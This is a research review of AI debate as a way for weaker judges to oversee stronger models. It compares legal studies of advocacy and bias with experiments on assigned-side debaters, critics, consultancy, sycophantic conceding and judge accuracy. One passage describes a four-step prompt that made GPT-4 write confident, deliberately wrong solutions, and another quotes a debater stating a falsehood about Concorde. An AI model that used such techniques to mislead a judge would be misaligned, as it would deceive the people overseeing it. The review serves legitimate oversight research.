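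The data came from a larger experiment by Michael Block and colleagues, also published in 2000, in which a referee settled a dispute between two parties. One party deserved to lose and held information that would discredit his case. In the adversarial version, the referee stayed passive while the parties controlled what information was revealed. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the investigation.

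When only the party in the wrong knew about the damaging information, the inquisitorial referees uncovered more and decided more accurately. When the other party had some clue about what was being hidden, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. An opponent is therefore most useful when it has some idea of what is being hidden, so two copies of the same AI model should be best at exposing each other's omissions when both are given the same files. If only one debater has seen the files, a judge who asks questions may achieve more than an opponent who doesn't know what to ask.

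### Less biased judges and evenly matched evidence

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and E. Allan Lind tested Fuller and Randall's claim about premature judgment in a 1972 experiment. They led some participants to expect that the defendant in an assault case was guilty, then presented the evidence to everyone. Some participants heard two people present the opposing sides, and others heard one person present everything. The expectation of guilt had less influence on the verdicts of those who heard two presenters.

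The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška objected that the experiment was a poor imitation of an inquisitorial trial. Judges in continental Europe question witnesses and direct the inquiry, whereas these participants only listened in both conditions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about debate and consultancy than about real legal systems. But it measured how much an expectation influenced the verdict, not how often the verdict was correct, and a judge with an accurate first impression might be better off keeping it.

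In a 1973 experiment by the same researchers, law students played lawyers who could pay to discover facts about a case. Those with a partisan role searched harder when the early facts went against their client. Dewatripont and Tirole's model would predict this of advocates with something to win, and it gives weak cases a thorough hearing. It also distorted the evidence, because the judge received a more even mixture of facts than the case contained.

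*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial judge who compares the most favorable piece of evidence from each side and a neutral investigator who averages all the evidence collected. Neither method is always better. If nine studies find that a drug doesn't work and one finds that it does, a judge who sees only the best study from each side won't know that the count was nine to one.

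Judges may respond to contests between committed opponents by splitting the difference. Block and Parker found that decision makers in adversarial proceedings were more inclined than those in inquisitorial ones to divide the disputed money equally. That may be a tolerable compromise between two people with a claim to the money, but a judge of a factual question who drifts toward 50% discards what the evidence showed.

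A debater who firmly holds a weak position can mislead the judge without saying anything false, by making the question look closer than it is. The opponent can reduce this effect by telling the judge how much of the overall evidence supports each side. Asking both debaters to agree on this before they argue would be better, since neither would have to give up its answer.

Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book *Procedural Justice* collects their experiments on which legal system better serves justice. Participants preferred adversarial procedures regardless of which kind they were used to in their own countries. This preference may make people more willing to accept a verdict, but it isn't evidence that the verdict is right.

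### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Companies and committees sometimes ask one member to argue against a plan that everyone else likes. Like an AI debater with an assigned position, this devil's advocate may not hold the view they argue for. Psychologists have compared devil's advocates with people who really disagree.

In a 2001 study, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers had groups discuss a personal-injury case. Some groups included a sincere dissenter, and others had a devil's advocate whose own opinion was either unknown to the group, known to match the assigned position, or known to be the opposite. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate.

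The devil's advocate who agreed with the assigned position held the same belief as the sincere dissenter but still had less effect, so insincerity can't be the whole explanation. Playing a role may itself weaken dissent, because people can't change the mind of someone who is following instructions and may give that person less credit for courage. In another 2001 study, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

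Assigned criticism can still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on business decision-making found that devil's advocacy, in which someone criticizes a plan, led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. The results were less consistent for dialectical inquiry, in which someone argues for a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Devil's advocacy is closer to proposer-critic debate and dialectical inquiry is closer to assigned-position debate, so the comparison mildly favors letting the second debater criticize without having to defend an answer of its own.

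Groups tend to look for information that supports the choice they already favor. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured this tendency in 2002 by recording what information groups chose to read. They too found that real disagreement among the members reduced it more than an assigned devil's advocate did.

These studies are weaker evidence about AI debate than they appear. They measured how dissent affected other group members who shared in the decision, whereas a debate judge doesn't take part in the argument. When both sides' positions are assigned, a judge who discounts assigned arguments should discount them equally. Sincerity could also make a mistaken dissenter more convincing. Still, the studies give developers a reason to test whether judges react differently when they know that the protocol assigned the sides.

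### How an assigned side changes people's beliefs

Many advocates come to believe the side they were assigned, so a comparison between assigned and sincere advocates can't assume that the assigned ones keep their own opinions. *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (Eigen and Listokin, 2012) reports a survey of students after moot court competitions (practice appeals) at four American law schools. The students had not chosen their sides, but they overwhelmingly thought that the law favored the side they had argued.

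Practicing lawyers also tend to overrate their cases, but they may have taken those cases because they believed in them. Eigen and Listokin's students were randomly assigned their sides, which rules this out. The more overconfident students also got lower marks for advocacy from their writing instructors. This is only a correlation, and weaker students may have been worse at both judging cases and arguing them. Still, it doesn't support the idea that advocates have to believe in their side to argue it well.

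The students in that study had typically spent more than 30 hours on their case. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found a similar bias after 40 minutes or less. In a class exercise, 391 law students worked in groups of three on a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. In each group, one student represented the government, one the defendant, and one played a justice. Afterward they predicted anonymously who would win the real case. About 50% of the government's lawyers predicted a win for the government, compared with 40% of the justices and 20% of the defendant's lawyers.

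In two of the six semesters, half the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 points among students who got their roles in class and didn't see one. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit, but they give little reason to rely on the reminder. Students in one semester who had known their side for five days were about as biased as the others.

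The study shows that the two groups couldn't both be right, but not which one was wrong, since nobody knows the true chance that the government would have won. A gap of 30 points is also consistent with 70% of the students being unaffected.

These students kept some of their assigned opinion after the argument ended, when they no longer had any reason to win. Their views of one case don't measure their honesty in general, but the result casts doubt on Samuel Johnson's belief that advocates stop pretending when they leave the courtroom. It also complicates the idea of a debater that privately disagrees with its assigned answer, because people in that position may soon stop disagreeing. They become more sincere, but their confidence is then weaker evidence that they are right.

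Professional training doesn't reliably keep experts from favoring the side that hired them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a lawyer spent 15 minutes discussing the case with them, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defense. The experts then used standard checklists to score how psychopathic the offenders were and how likely they were to reoffend.

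On the psychopathy checklist, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defense's experts. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defense expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in that direction in fewer than 3% of pairs. The difference was smaller on a second checklist that leaves less room for interpretation. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the assignment was fake.

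The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert was biased. The study's main strength is that it assigned experts to sides at random. Data from real trials show similar differences, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such data can't explain them, because lawyers may hire experts who already lean their way.

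Later experiments on a different task have had mixed results. Melanie Sauerland and colleagues gave participants letters from the defense or the prosecution and found that the letters biased their assessments of a witness statement. Arbiyah and colleagues used the same letters and found no such effect. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people trained in legal psychology to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse for the defense, for a lawyer supporting the prosecution, or for the court.

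The assigned side had no statistically significant effect on how credible participants rated the allegation (p = 0.06), but the study had fewer participants than planned and could have missed a modest effect. When participants said which evidence was most important, those working for the defense put slightly more emphasis on evidence against the allegation (p = 0.047). An assigned side may change what people notice before it changes their conclusions, which would make the bias harder for them to detect.

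Otzipka and Volbert also had half of their participants compare every piece of evidence with every competing explanation in a grid, but this didn't reduce the bias. Sauerland's team also failed to reduce it by telling people to consider information on both sides or by giving them alternative scenarios.

Some methods for reducing bias have worked in other settings. In a 1997 study by Linda Babcock and colleagues, people negotiating a dispute lost their bias after writing down the weaknesses in their own case. Mark Schweizer had similar success in 2018 when he asked people to estimate each relevant probability separately, then showed them what their estimates implied when combined. Neither study used lawyers or legal questions.

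Spamann suggests that students who had studied the case neutrally before receiving a side might have formed more balanced opinions and kept them, though the exercise didn't test this. In an AI debate, a developer can ask a copy of the model that hasn't seen the assignment how likely each answer is to be right. The current debate can't influence that copy, but any effects of earlier training on assigned sides would remain.

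## Do judges do better when AI debaters are assigned a side or choose one?

None of the main experiments on AI debate answers this directly, because none of them tested the same questions with both assigned and chosen sides. They do show that an opponent helps when it can show the judge evidence the judge lacks, or when it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks what it says. Most of the early results came from debates with assigned sides, and the usual baseline made debate look better than it should.

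### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In 2023, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, which averaged about 28,000 characters, but the judge could not. Each question came with the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer, and in 91% of debates they started within five percentage points of even odds. In each round, the two debaters together could quote at most about 1.8% of the story.

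Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or passage, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early, so the usual reasons for error had little to do with anyone giving in. When GPT-4 was the debater, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

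In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the advantage reappeared with AI debaters. The setup was similar, in that judges could not see the story, debaters argued assigned sides, and software marked genuine quotations as verified.

| Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Much of the benefit came from the quotations. Khan and colleagues also showed a GPT-4-Turbo judge only the debaters' arguments, or only their quotations. The judge did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone, so the prose around the quotations mostly helped whoever had the wrong answer. A debater who has to defend a false answer could invent a different story if the judge had no way to verify quotations, and is much less dangerous when the judge can tell real evidence from fake.

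The same experiments give some support to vigorous advocacy. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 32 drafts of each speech and keeping the one that another model predicted a judge would like best. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debaters with the right answer gained more than those with the wrong one. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate. The models also often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, so judges may have succeeded partly because some debaters failed to defend their side.

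### Why the usual comparison flatters debate

Ordinary consultancy assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always follows the consultant's advice will be right only half the time, however much the consultant knows. Roger's open consultancy removes this limit by letting the consultant choose which answer to argue for.

When Kenton and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro the questions directly, it correctly answered 88% of those about an article, 84% of those with no hidden text and 71% of those with images. A judge who agreed with everything an open consultant said would match those scores without following the arguments, but would score only 50% in ordinary consultancy.

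So the difference between how well judges do with debate and with ordinary consultancy reflects both the benefit of hearing an opponent and the harm of sometimes making the consultant argue for a wrong answer. In debate, one side always has to argue for a wrong answer, but the judge also hears the other side defend the right one.

Ordinary consultancy still makes sense as a worst case, but it doesn't fairly represent the adviser a developer would use instead of debate. Open consultancy is a poor test of the worst case, because today's models mostly pick the answer they think is right, and a deceptive model might not.

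### Sorting old debates by what the model believed

Kenton and colleagues compared these formats on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. With assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on all of them. Debate did less well when compared with a judge answering alone. It still helped when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, except with the weakest judge. On questions with no hidden text, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

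Debaters that held their positions more firmly might not have fixed this. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

The results for open debate and open consultancy come from these same transcripts, sorted by the model's own answer, so no debater or consultant chose a side. Every debate already had one debater defending each answer, so labeling one of them the protagonist didn't change the transcript or the verdict. Open and assigned debate therefore have the same overall accuracy in this study by construction, and the results can't show which is better. The judges also didn't know which debater was defending the model's own answer, though in a real open debate that could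 be the most useful thing to tell them.

The sorted transcripts are still useful for comparing debate with consultancy. Judges tended to agree with a consultant defending the model's own answer, whether or not it was right. In debate, they accepted slightly fewer of the model's right answers and far fewer of its wrong ones. On questions about a hidden article, judges were still more accurate overall with consultancy, because the model was usually right and they usually agreed with it.

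A protocol can produce higher overall judge accuracy but a worse training signal. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, and take some invented acceptance rates that follow the pattern in the study. In consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of the model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. In debate, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right about 85% of the time in consultancy and 80% in debate. But being right raises the model's chance of reward by 40 percentage points in debate and only 25 in consultancy, so debate gives the model a stronger incentive to be right.

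When the consultant defended a wrong answer, judges did worse if it was also the model's own answer. This may be because a model argues better for something it believes. But the questions a model gets wrong are also harder than average, and Kenton and colleagues favor that explanation. Sorting old transcripts can't separate the two effects.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues let the second debater, the critic, choose whether to agree with the proposer's solution or object to it. The tasks are programming problems and abstract grid puzzles. After the critic chooses, both models make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The critic is told that it loses if it objects to a solution the judge accepts, so it gains nothing from objecting for the sake of it. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution alone.

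The judge can see the whole problem and the whole solution, so the debaters have no hidden text to quote. The judge has to work out whether the solution does what it should.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which stops a judge from doing well by approving everything. For each category of solution, correct and incorrect, an F1 score is calculated as

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

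Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves all 100 is 80% accurate and has an F1 of 0.89 on correct solutions but 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. A judge who rejects 10 of the 20 bad solutions, along with 4 good ones, is 86% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.75. A gain in macro-F1 can thus be much larger than the gain in accuracy.

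Debate helped in three of the five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In the last two columns below, the number before each arrow is for open consultancy and the number after is for debate.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong solutions accepted, as a share of all solutions | Correct verdicts in which the judge checked the work itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
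| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

The changes in the last two rows are not statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points. The result in the first row depends partly on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance in consultancy and cut debate's advantage to 7.3 points, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. With the original prompt, the judge's error rate in the same pairing fell from 19.5% to 12.1%, which is a more modest change than one might expect from the 14-point figure.

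In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better at telling good solutions from bad ones than the judge was alone, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic. One gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for 0 and approved it with 99% confidence.

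Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and no one audited the AI model's ratings of whether each judge had checked the work. But a further test fits the explanation. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B version, debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the better judge needed less help.

A critic that is free to agree can agree too easily. Across the five pairings, critics endorsed a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of all cases. They objected to a correct one in fewer than 2% of the puzzles and in 3% to 11% of the programming problems. A critic assigned to object would never endorse a wrong solution, but it would usually have had to attack a correct one, since 60% to 74% of the solutions were correct. The judge also couldn't learn anything from the fact that it objected, because it would always object. Elasky and colleagues didn't test such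 a critic, so their results don't show which kind serves the judge better.

Debaters that concede whenever a test goes against them may concede when they are right. While preparing the study, the researchers reviewed 1,140 programming tasks from BigCodeBench, a popular benchmark, and found a problem with the instructions or the tests in 57% of them. One task asked for a series as long as the number of days in a range, counting both end dates, which makes ten days for January 1 to 10. The official test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that gave ten and were marked wrong, though either would have been right to keep defending its code.

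### Do the later speeches matter?

Debaters who hold their positions firmly during an exchange can improve the judge's verdict only if the exchange affects it. Elasky and colleagues tested whether it does by showing the judge the proposer's solution and the critic's opening assessment, but not the speeches that followed. In the three pairings where debate helped, the short version worked about as well as the full debate, and the judge reached the same verdict both times in 94% to 99% of cases.

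Other studies found similar results. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Khan and colleagues got their best results with AI judges after one or two rounds, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became clearly less accurate after the second.

Longer exchanges change some judges' verdicts. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the later speeches changed 132 of 988 verdicts by the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B. In 104 of these cases, the judge switched from rejecting the solution to accepting it. Overall, the changes barely affected its error rate.

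Individual debates show why holding to a position may not help. One critic raised a sound objection to a puzzle solution and then dropped it, but the judge went back to the objection, checked it against the examples and correctly rejected the solution. Another critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, and when the proposer quoted the row again, the critic repeated its claim without rereading the row. A third traced a program by hand, forgot a step, and gave the same faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. A rule that let the second and third critics withdraw their objections would not have deprived the judge of anything useful.

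These results limit how much firmness could have mattered in these debates, but they don't show what a concession would do. The critics weren't allowed to change sides, and a critic admitting "I was wrong about that row" might sway a judge far more than another round of argument. All three studies also used models that had already been trained, and speeches that don't change a verdict could still affect what a model learns in training.

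### Judges who already have an answer

Judges often have a view before a debate starts. In their 2026 study of prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues asked people about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each person said whether the technology existed, then chose between two more specific claims about it. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with assigned sides or questioned a single consultant, and chose again.

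Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. With consultancy, accuracy stayed roughly the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but people's average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

In the debate group, people who began with a false general belief improved more (from 20% to 44%) than those who began with a true one (from 62% to 70%), although neither change was statistically significant on its own. The debate group also started about ten percentage points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. After the sessions, the two groups were about nine points apart, which could be chance with samples this small.

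AI judges benefited much less reliably. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the larger models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so debaters had more chances to mislead them than to correct them.

The researchers also told AI judges to start with a true or a false belief about the technology. Debate tended to reinforce whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 started with. Its accuracy went from 91% to 93% with a true belief and from 13% to 8% with a false one. Consultancy moved its accuracy toward 50%, from 92% to 75% with a true belief and from 11% to 21% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more readily, and debate raised its accuracy from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief. Hearing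 both sides may let some judges pick out the arguments they already agree with, while a lone consultant gives them only one case to accept or resist.

Rahman and colleagues' 2025 study had more encouraging results on topics on which people hold stronger views. It compared judges with mainstream and skeptical views on COVID-19, and also used claims about climate change. Debate did better than consultancy, and AI judges given human-like personas did better than both people and AI judges without personas. Carro and colleagues note that people in that study judged several debates, so one debate could have influenced how they judged the next. In Carro and colleagues' own study, each person judged only one.

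The supersonic aircraft debate also shows how assigning a side can push a debater to be less candid. One debater had to claim that the United States had funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and decided it wasn't viable, and to argue consistently with the false belief that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the first round, which the two debaters wrote without seeing each other's speeches, its opponent cited Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The debater argued that the United States couldn't have banned such flights, because "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." It was following its instructions, but a reader who hadn't heard of Concorde had no verified quotation to consult. The protocol all but required a false statement of fact, whereas a false side in Khan and colleagues' debates could often be defended by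 stretching the meaning of real passages.

### The missing comparison

To test whether choosing a side helps the judge, researchers would need to randomize whether debaters choose or are assigned sides, and keep the questions, models and judges the same. In its review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues' 2026 paper cites only Kenton and colleagues as an example of debaters choosing their position, but those debaters didn't really choose. Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments did let models choose, but they used questions with no agreed answer and measured persuasiveness, so they can't show whether judges became more accurate.

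When two debaters argue for two different answers, the judge hears a case for both, whoever picks the sides. Letting one debater choose can therefore affect the judge's decision in only a few ways. The debater who chose might argue better or more candidly, the other might give up sooner, or the judge might learn which side was chosen and give it more weight. To separate this last effect from the others, an experiment should tell only some of the judges which side was chosen. If the model chooses the right answer 84% of the time, a judge who knows its choice can score 84% by always picking that answer, so the debate has helped only if the judge scores higher than that.

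A further version would compare a second debater that is allowed to agree, as Elasky and colleagues did, with one that must object to the same solutions. Researchers should record each model's answer before the debate and report judges' performance separately for right and wrong answers. A protocol that performs well on average could still fail on the questions the model gets wrong, where a developer most needs a judge.

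## Do AI debaters hold their positions under pressure from opponents and judges?

AI models often yield to other models, but most of the evidence comes from discussions in which they were free to change their minds. When models are assigned an answer to defend, the best-documented failure is that they reveal in their own speeches that their side is wrong, even without pressure from an opponent or a judge.

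### Debaters that argue against themselves

In a self-defeating argument, a debater admits or hints that its own assigned answer is wrong. The debater assigned "no bug" in the code example might try to defend the function by writing, "The function returns the largest number, as long as at least one number is positive," which describes the bug.

When Khan and colleagues tried exam questions in mathematics and other subjects for their debates, a debater defending the wrong answer had to build a proof with an error in it, and it would often concede or point out the error. The researchers attributed this to RLHF, which tends to reward honesty. Rewriting the prompts didn't solve the problem, and one small change to the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. They expected better results from "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions without the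 usual safety training.

The researchers chose the science-fiction stories partly because debaters rarely made self-defeating arguments about them. A long story contains many quotations that can make a tempting wrong answer look right. How firmly a model holds its position therefore depends a good deal on how defensible its assigned answer is. Concessions probably also explain less of the judges' success in debates about the stories than they would in debates about algebra.

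A small follow-up project, written for an AI safety course in 2024, tested GPT-4 on algebra. GPT-4 usually defeated its own case, even when instructed not to deviate from its assigned answer. The project then replaced the usual instruction with a sequence of four prompts. GPT-4 first had to answer the question. It was then shown the incorrect answer and had to say what mistakes could lead to it, describe one of them in detail, and write a complete wrong solution as a confident student would. With these prompts, the self-defeating arguments almost disappeared.

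Khan and colleagues had warned that telling a model it has the wrong answer makes it more likely to reveal that. The four-step prompt may have avoided this by asking the model to imitate a student's mistake, which is a more ordinary request than asking it to deceive. But the prompt made the debater firmer by making it less candid, since it now presents a step it knows to be false as true. The prompt also works only if somebody already knows which answer is wrong, and a developer who knew that wouldn't need the debate.

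### Does the leak help the judge?

If the debater with the wrong answer always conceded, the judge would always be right. But Khan and colleagues point out that the protocol would then be useless on questions where the model doesn't know the answer. They recommend that researchers improve debaters by making them more persuasive on both sides rather than by tuning them for the judge's accuracy. Researchers who tune for accuracy could mistake a prompt that causes more concessions for an improvement.

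An example with invented numbers shows where the harm occurs. Suppose two copies of a model debate, and the model's own answer is right on 84% of questions. When both copies defend their assigned sides, the judge is right 76% of the time. Now suppose that a copy defending an answer the model disbelieves reveals its disbelief half the time, and that the judge always sides against it when it does.

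| Questions | Judge's accuracy without leaks | With leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer is right (84%) | 76% | 88% |
| Model's own answer is wrong (16%) | 76% | 38% |
| All questions | 76% | 80% |

The leaks raise overall accuracy, but on questions the model gets wrong, the debater defending the correct answer is the one that gives in. A leak mostly reveals the model's own answer to the judge. The developer could get that answer more easily by asking the model directly, which would also be more accurate (84% rather than 80%). A deceptive model would have no reason to leak.

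### Models that are free to agree

Much more research has measured how models respond to one another in discussions aimed at agreement. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025), two or three models answered multiple-choice questions and then revised their answers over five rounds. Before each revision, a model read the others' solutions, which the prompt called "additional advice."

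Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. Let *D* be the set of questions on which the models disagreed at the start and at least one was right. Let *F* be the set of questions on which the models did not all finish with the right answer. Then

disagreement collapse rate = |*D* ∩ *F*| / |*D*|.

In some versions, a judge model read the discussion and had to choose one of the models' answers. For these versions, the rate is the share of questions in *D* where the judge chose the wrong answer. The table gives the results for pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

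| Pair | MMLU-Pro, no judge | MMLU-Pro, judge | CommonsenseQA, no judge | CommonsenseQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3-32B | 62.7% | 45.8% | 81.7% | 41.3% |
| Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 62.1% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 41.2% |
| One of each | 55.3% | 41.6% | 80.4% | 35.5% |

The formula behind these rates counts a disagreement as "collapsed" both when the model with the right answer gives in and when both models keep their first answers to the end. A high rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models with the right answer keep giving in, and two debaters who followed a no-concession rule perfectly would score 100%. The high rates also apply to a minority of questions, because the models often agreed from the start. In the MMLU-Pro discussions between identical models, the failures made up about 10% of all questions.

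The judge's results are less impressive than the drop in the table suggests. When two models disagree and one is right, picking one of their first answers at random would fail 50% of the time, compared with 36% to 46% for the judge.

Yao and colleagues also counted how often individual models abandoned correct answers, and had GPT-5-mini rate how much each model was echoing the others. The two measures were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.90), which they take as a sign that models switch through superficial agreement. But part of this correlation comes from how they set up the rating. They told GPT-5-mini to look for answers that had changed to match the others without independent reasoning, so abandoning a correct answer tends to raise both measures.

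### Do troublemakers improve a discussion?

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of temperament directly by writing eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" to a "peacemaker," and trying every combination for each pair of models. On CommonsenseQA, the accuracy of two Qwen models ranged from 82.0%, when both were peacemakers, to 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without a temperament prompt. The Qwen–Llama pair ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without one.

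The paper recommends mixing the two temperaments because the best combinations often paired a more independent model with a more agreeable one. But the Qwen–Llama pair did best on CommonsenseQA with two troublemakers. The improvements over using no prompt were also small, about 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points, and the best of 45 or 81 combinations will usually beat that baseline slightly by luck. The evidence against pairing two peacemakers is stronger than the evidence for any particular mixture.

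The word "troublemaker" is also misleading. The most extreme troublemaker's prompt told the model to put accuracy and honesty first and not to adjust its views to please others. The most extreme peacemaker's prompt told it to agree with the other models even if that made it less accurate. Neither prompt told a model to defend an answer whatever the evidence, so the experiment didn't test stubbornness. It does support telling debaters not to please each other.

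Models echoed each other less in the first round than in later ones. Yao and colleagues suggest stopping after two or three rounds, or sooner if the models' positions are converging but their reasoning isn't improving.

### Peer influence or second thoughts?

Hao and colleagues found that models often change their answers without any outside input. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used two controls to separate these changes from peer influence. In the debate condition, each of ten copies of a small model answered a question and then revised its answer twice after reading the other nine copies' reasoning. In the self-correction control, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In the other control, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems.

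The experiment used difficult exam questions in subjects such as physics and logic, as well as math problems with unusually large numbers. The table shows how often a copy in the debate condition gave up a correct answer and how often it corrected a wrong one.

| Model | Questions | Gave up a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 6.9% | 18.8% |
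| Qwen2.5-7B | Exam | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Exam | 21.4% | 15.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Mathematics | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Exam | 14.8% | 17.7% |

The 70% for Ministral probably has little to do with persuasion. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each reply on the mathematics problems to 350 tokens (pieces of words), and reading other copies' work made Ministral write longer replies that hit the limit before giving a usable answer. With the same limit on the exam questions, 82% of Ministral's answers were invalid, so the researchers raised that limit to 1,024 tokens.

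The controls show that debating other copies increased agreement on the exam questions but didn't improve accuracy. An average of 90% of the Qwen copies ended up with the same answer after debating, compared with 82% after self-correction and 81% after reading unrelated reasoning. A majority vote was right 61% of the time after debate, 67% after self-correction and 65% after unrelated reasoning.

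The paper also reports that models adopted the most popular answer from the previous round up to 85.5% of the time, and calls this sycophancy. That figure comes from the Qwen copies on the exam questions, where only 13% of those with a correct answer gave it up. When most of a group already agrees, most of its members will give the popular answer in the next round even if none of them switch. A follow-up with a larger Qwen model produced a higher figure, 95.4%, which is equally hard to interpret without knowing how many copies switched.

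Both studies used consensus discussions, so their rates are poor estimates of how often a debater with an assigned side would give in. Their methods are more useful for studying debate. In particular, a study of concessions in debate needs a condition in which the debater gets another turn without seeing a new argument.

### Twenty turns on an assigned side

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) offers a closer comparison because its models had assigned sides. Two models discussed one of 20 controversial topics, such as free college or the death penalty, for 20 turns. According to their prompts, one model "intrinsically" believed a supporting view and the other an opposing view. After each turn, each model rated its agreement with six statements about the topic on a scale from 1 to 5.

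Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward the middle, whichever side they were assigned. GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

Grok's stability may reflect a stance it already leaned toward rather than an ability to hold an assigned role. When Ko and Geiping gave models no side, Grok's answers leaned toward supporting the proposals, while Claude Haiku's fell slightly below the midpoint. A model that keeps defending a view it would have chosen anyway hasn't shown that it can hold one it wouldn't have chosen. A fair test of firmness has to compare each model's assigned stance with the stance it takes without an assignment.

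Ko and Geiping also converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, then measured how far apart the two models' final replies were. Final replies were about 24% closer together on average in mixed pairs than in discussions between copies of the same model. The figure was 68% for two small GPT models and about zero for Grok and Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. Closer replies don't always indicate agreement, since in some of Grok's discussions the replies became similar while the stances stayed apart.

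Forceful language did not indicate firmness either. An AI rater scored conversations between each model and a copy of itself on several traits, using a scale from 0 to 1. Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 0.84 for both intensity and agreement, but only 0.03 for rebutting the other side. A judge could easily mistake this style for a committed defense.

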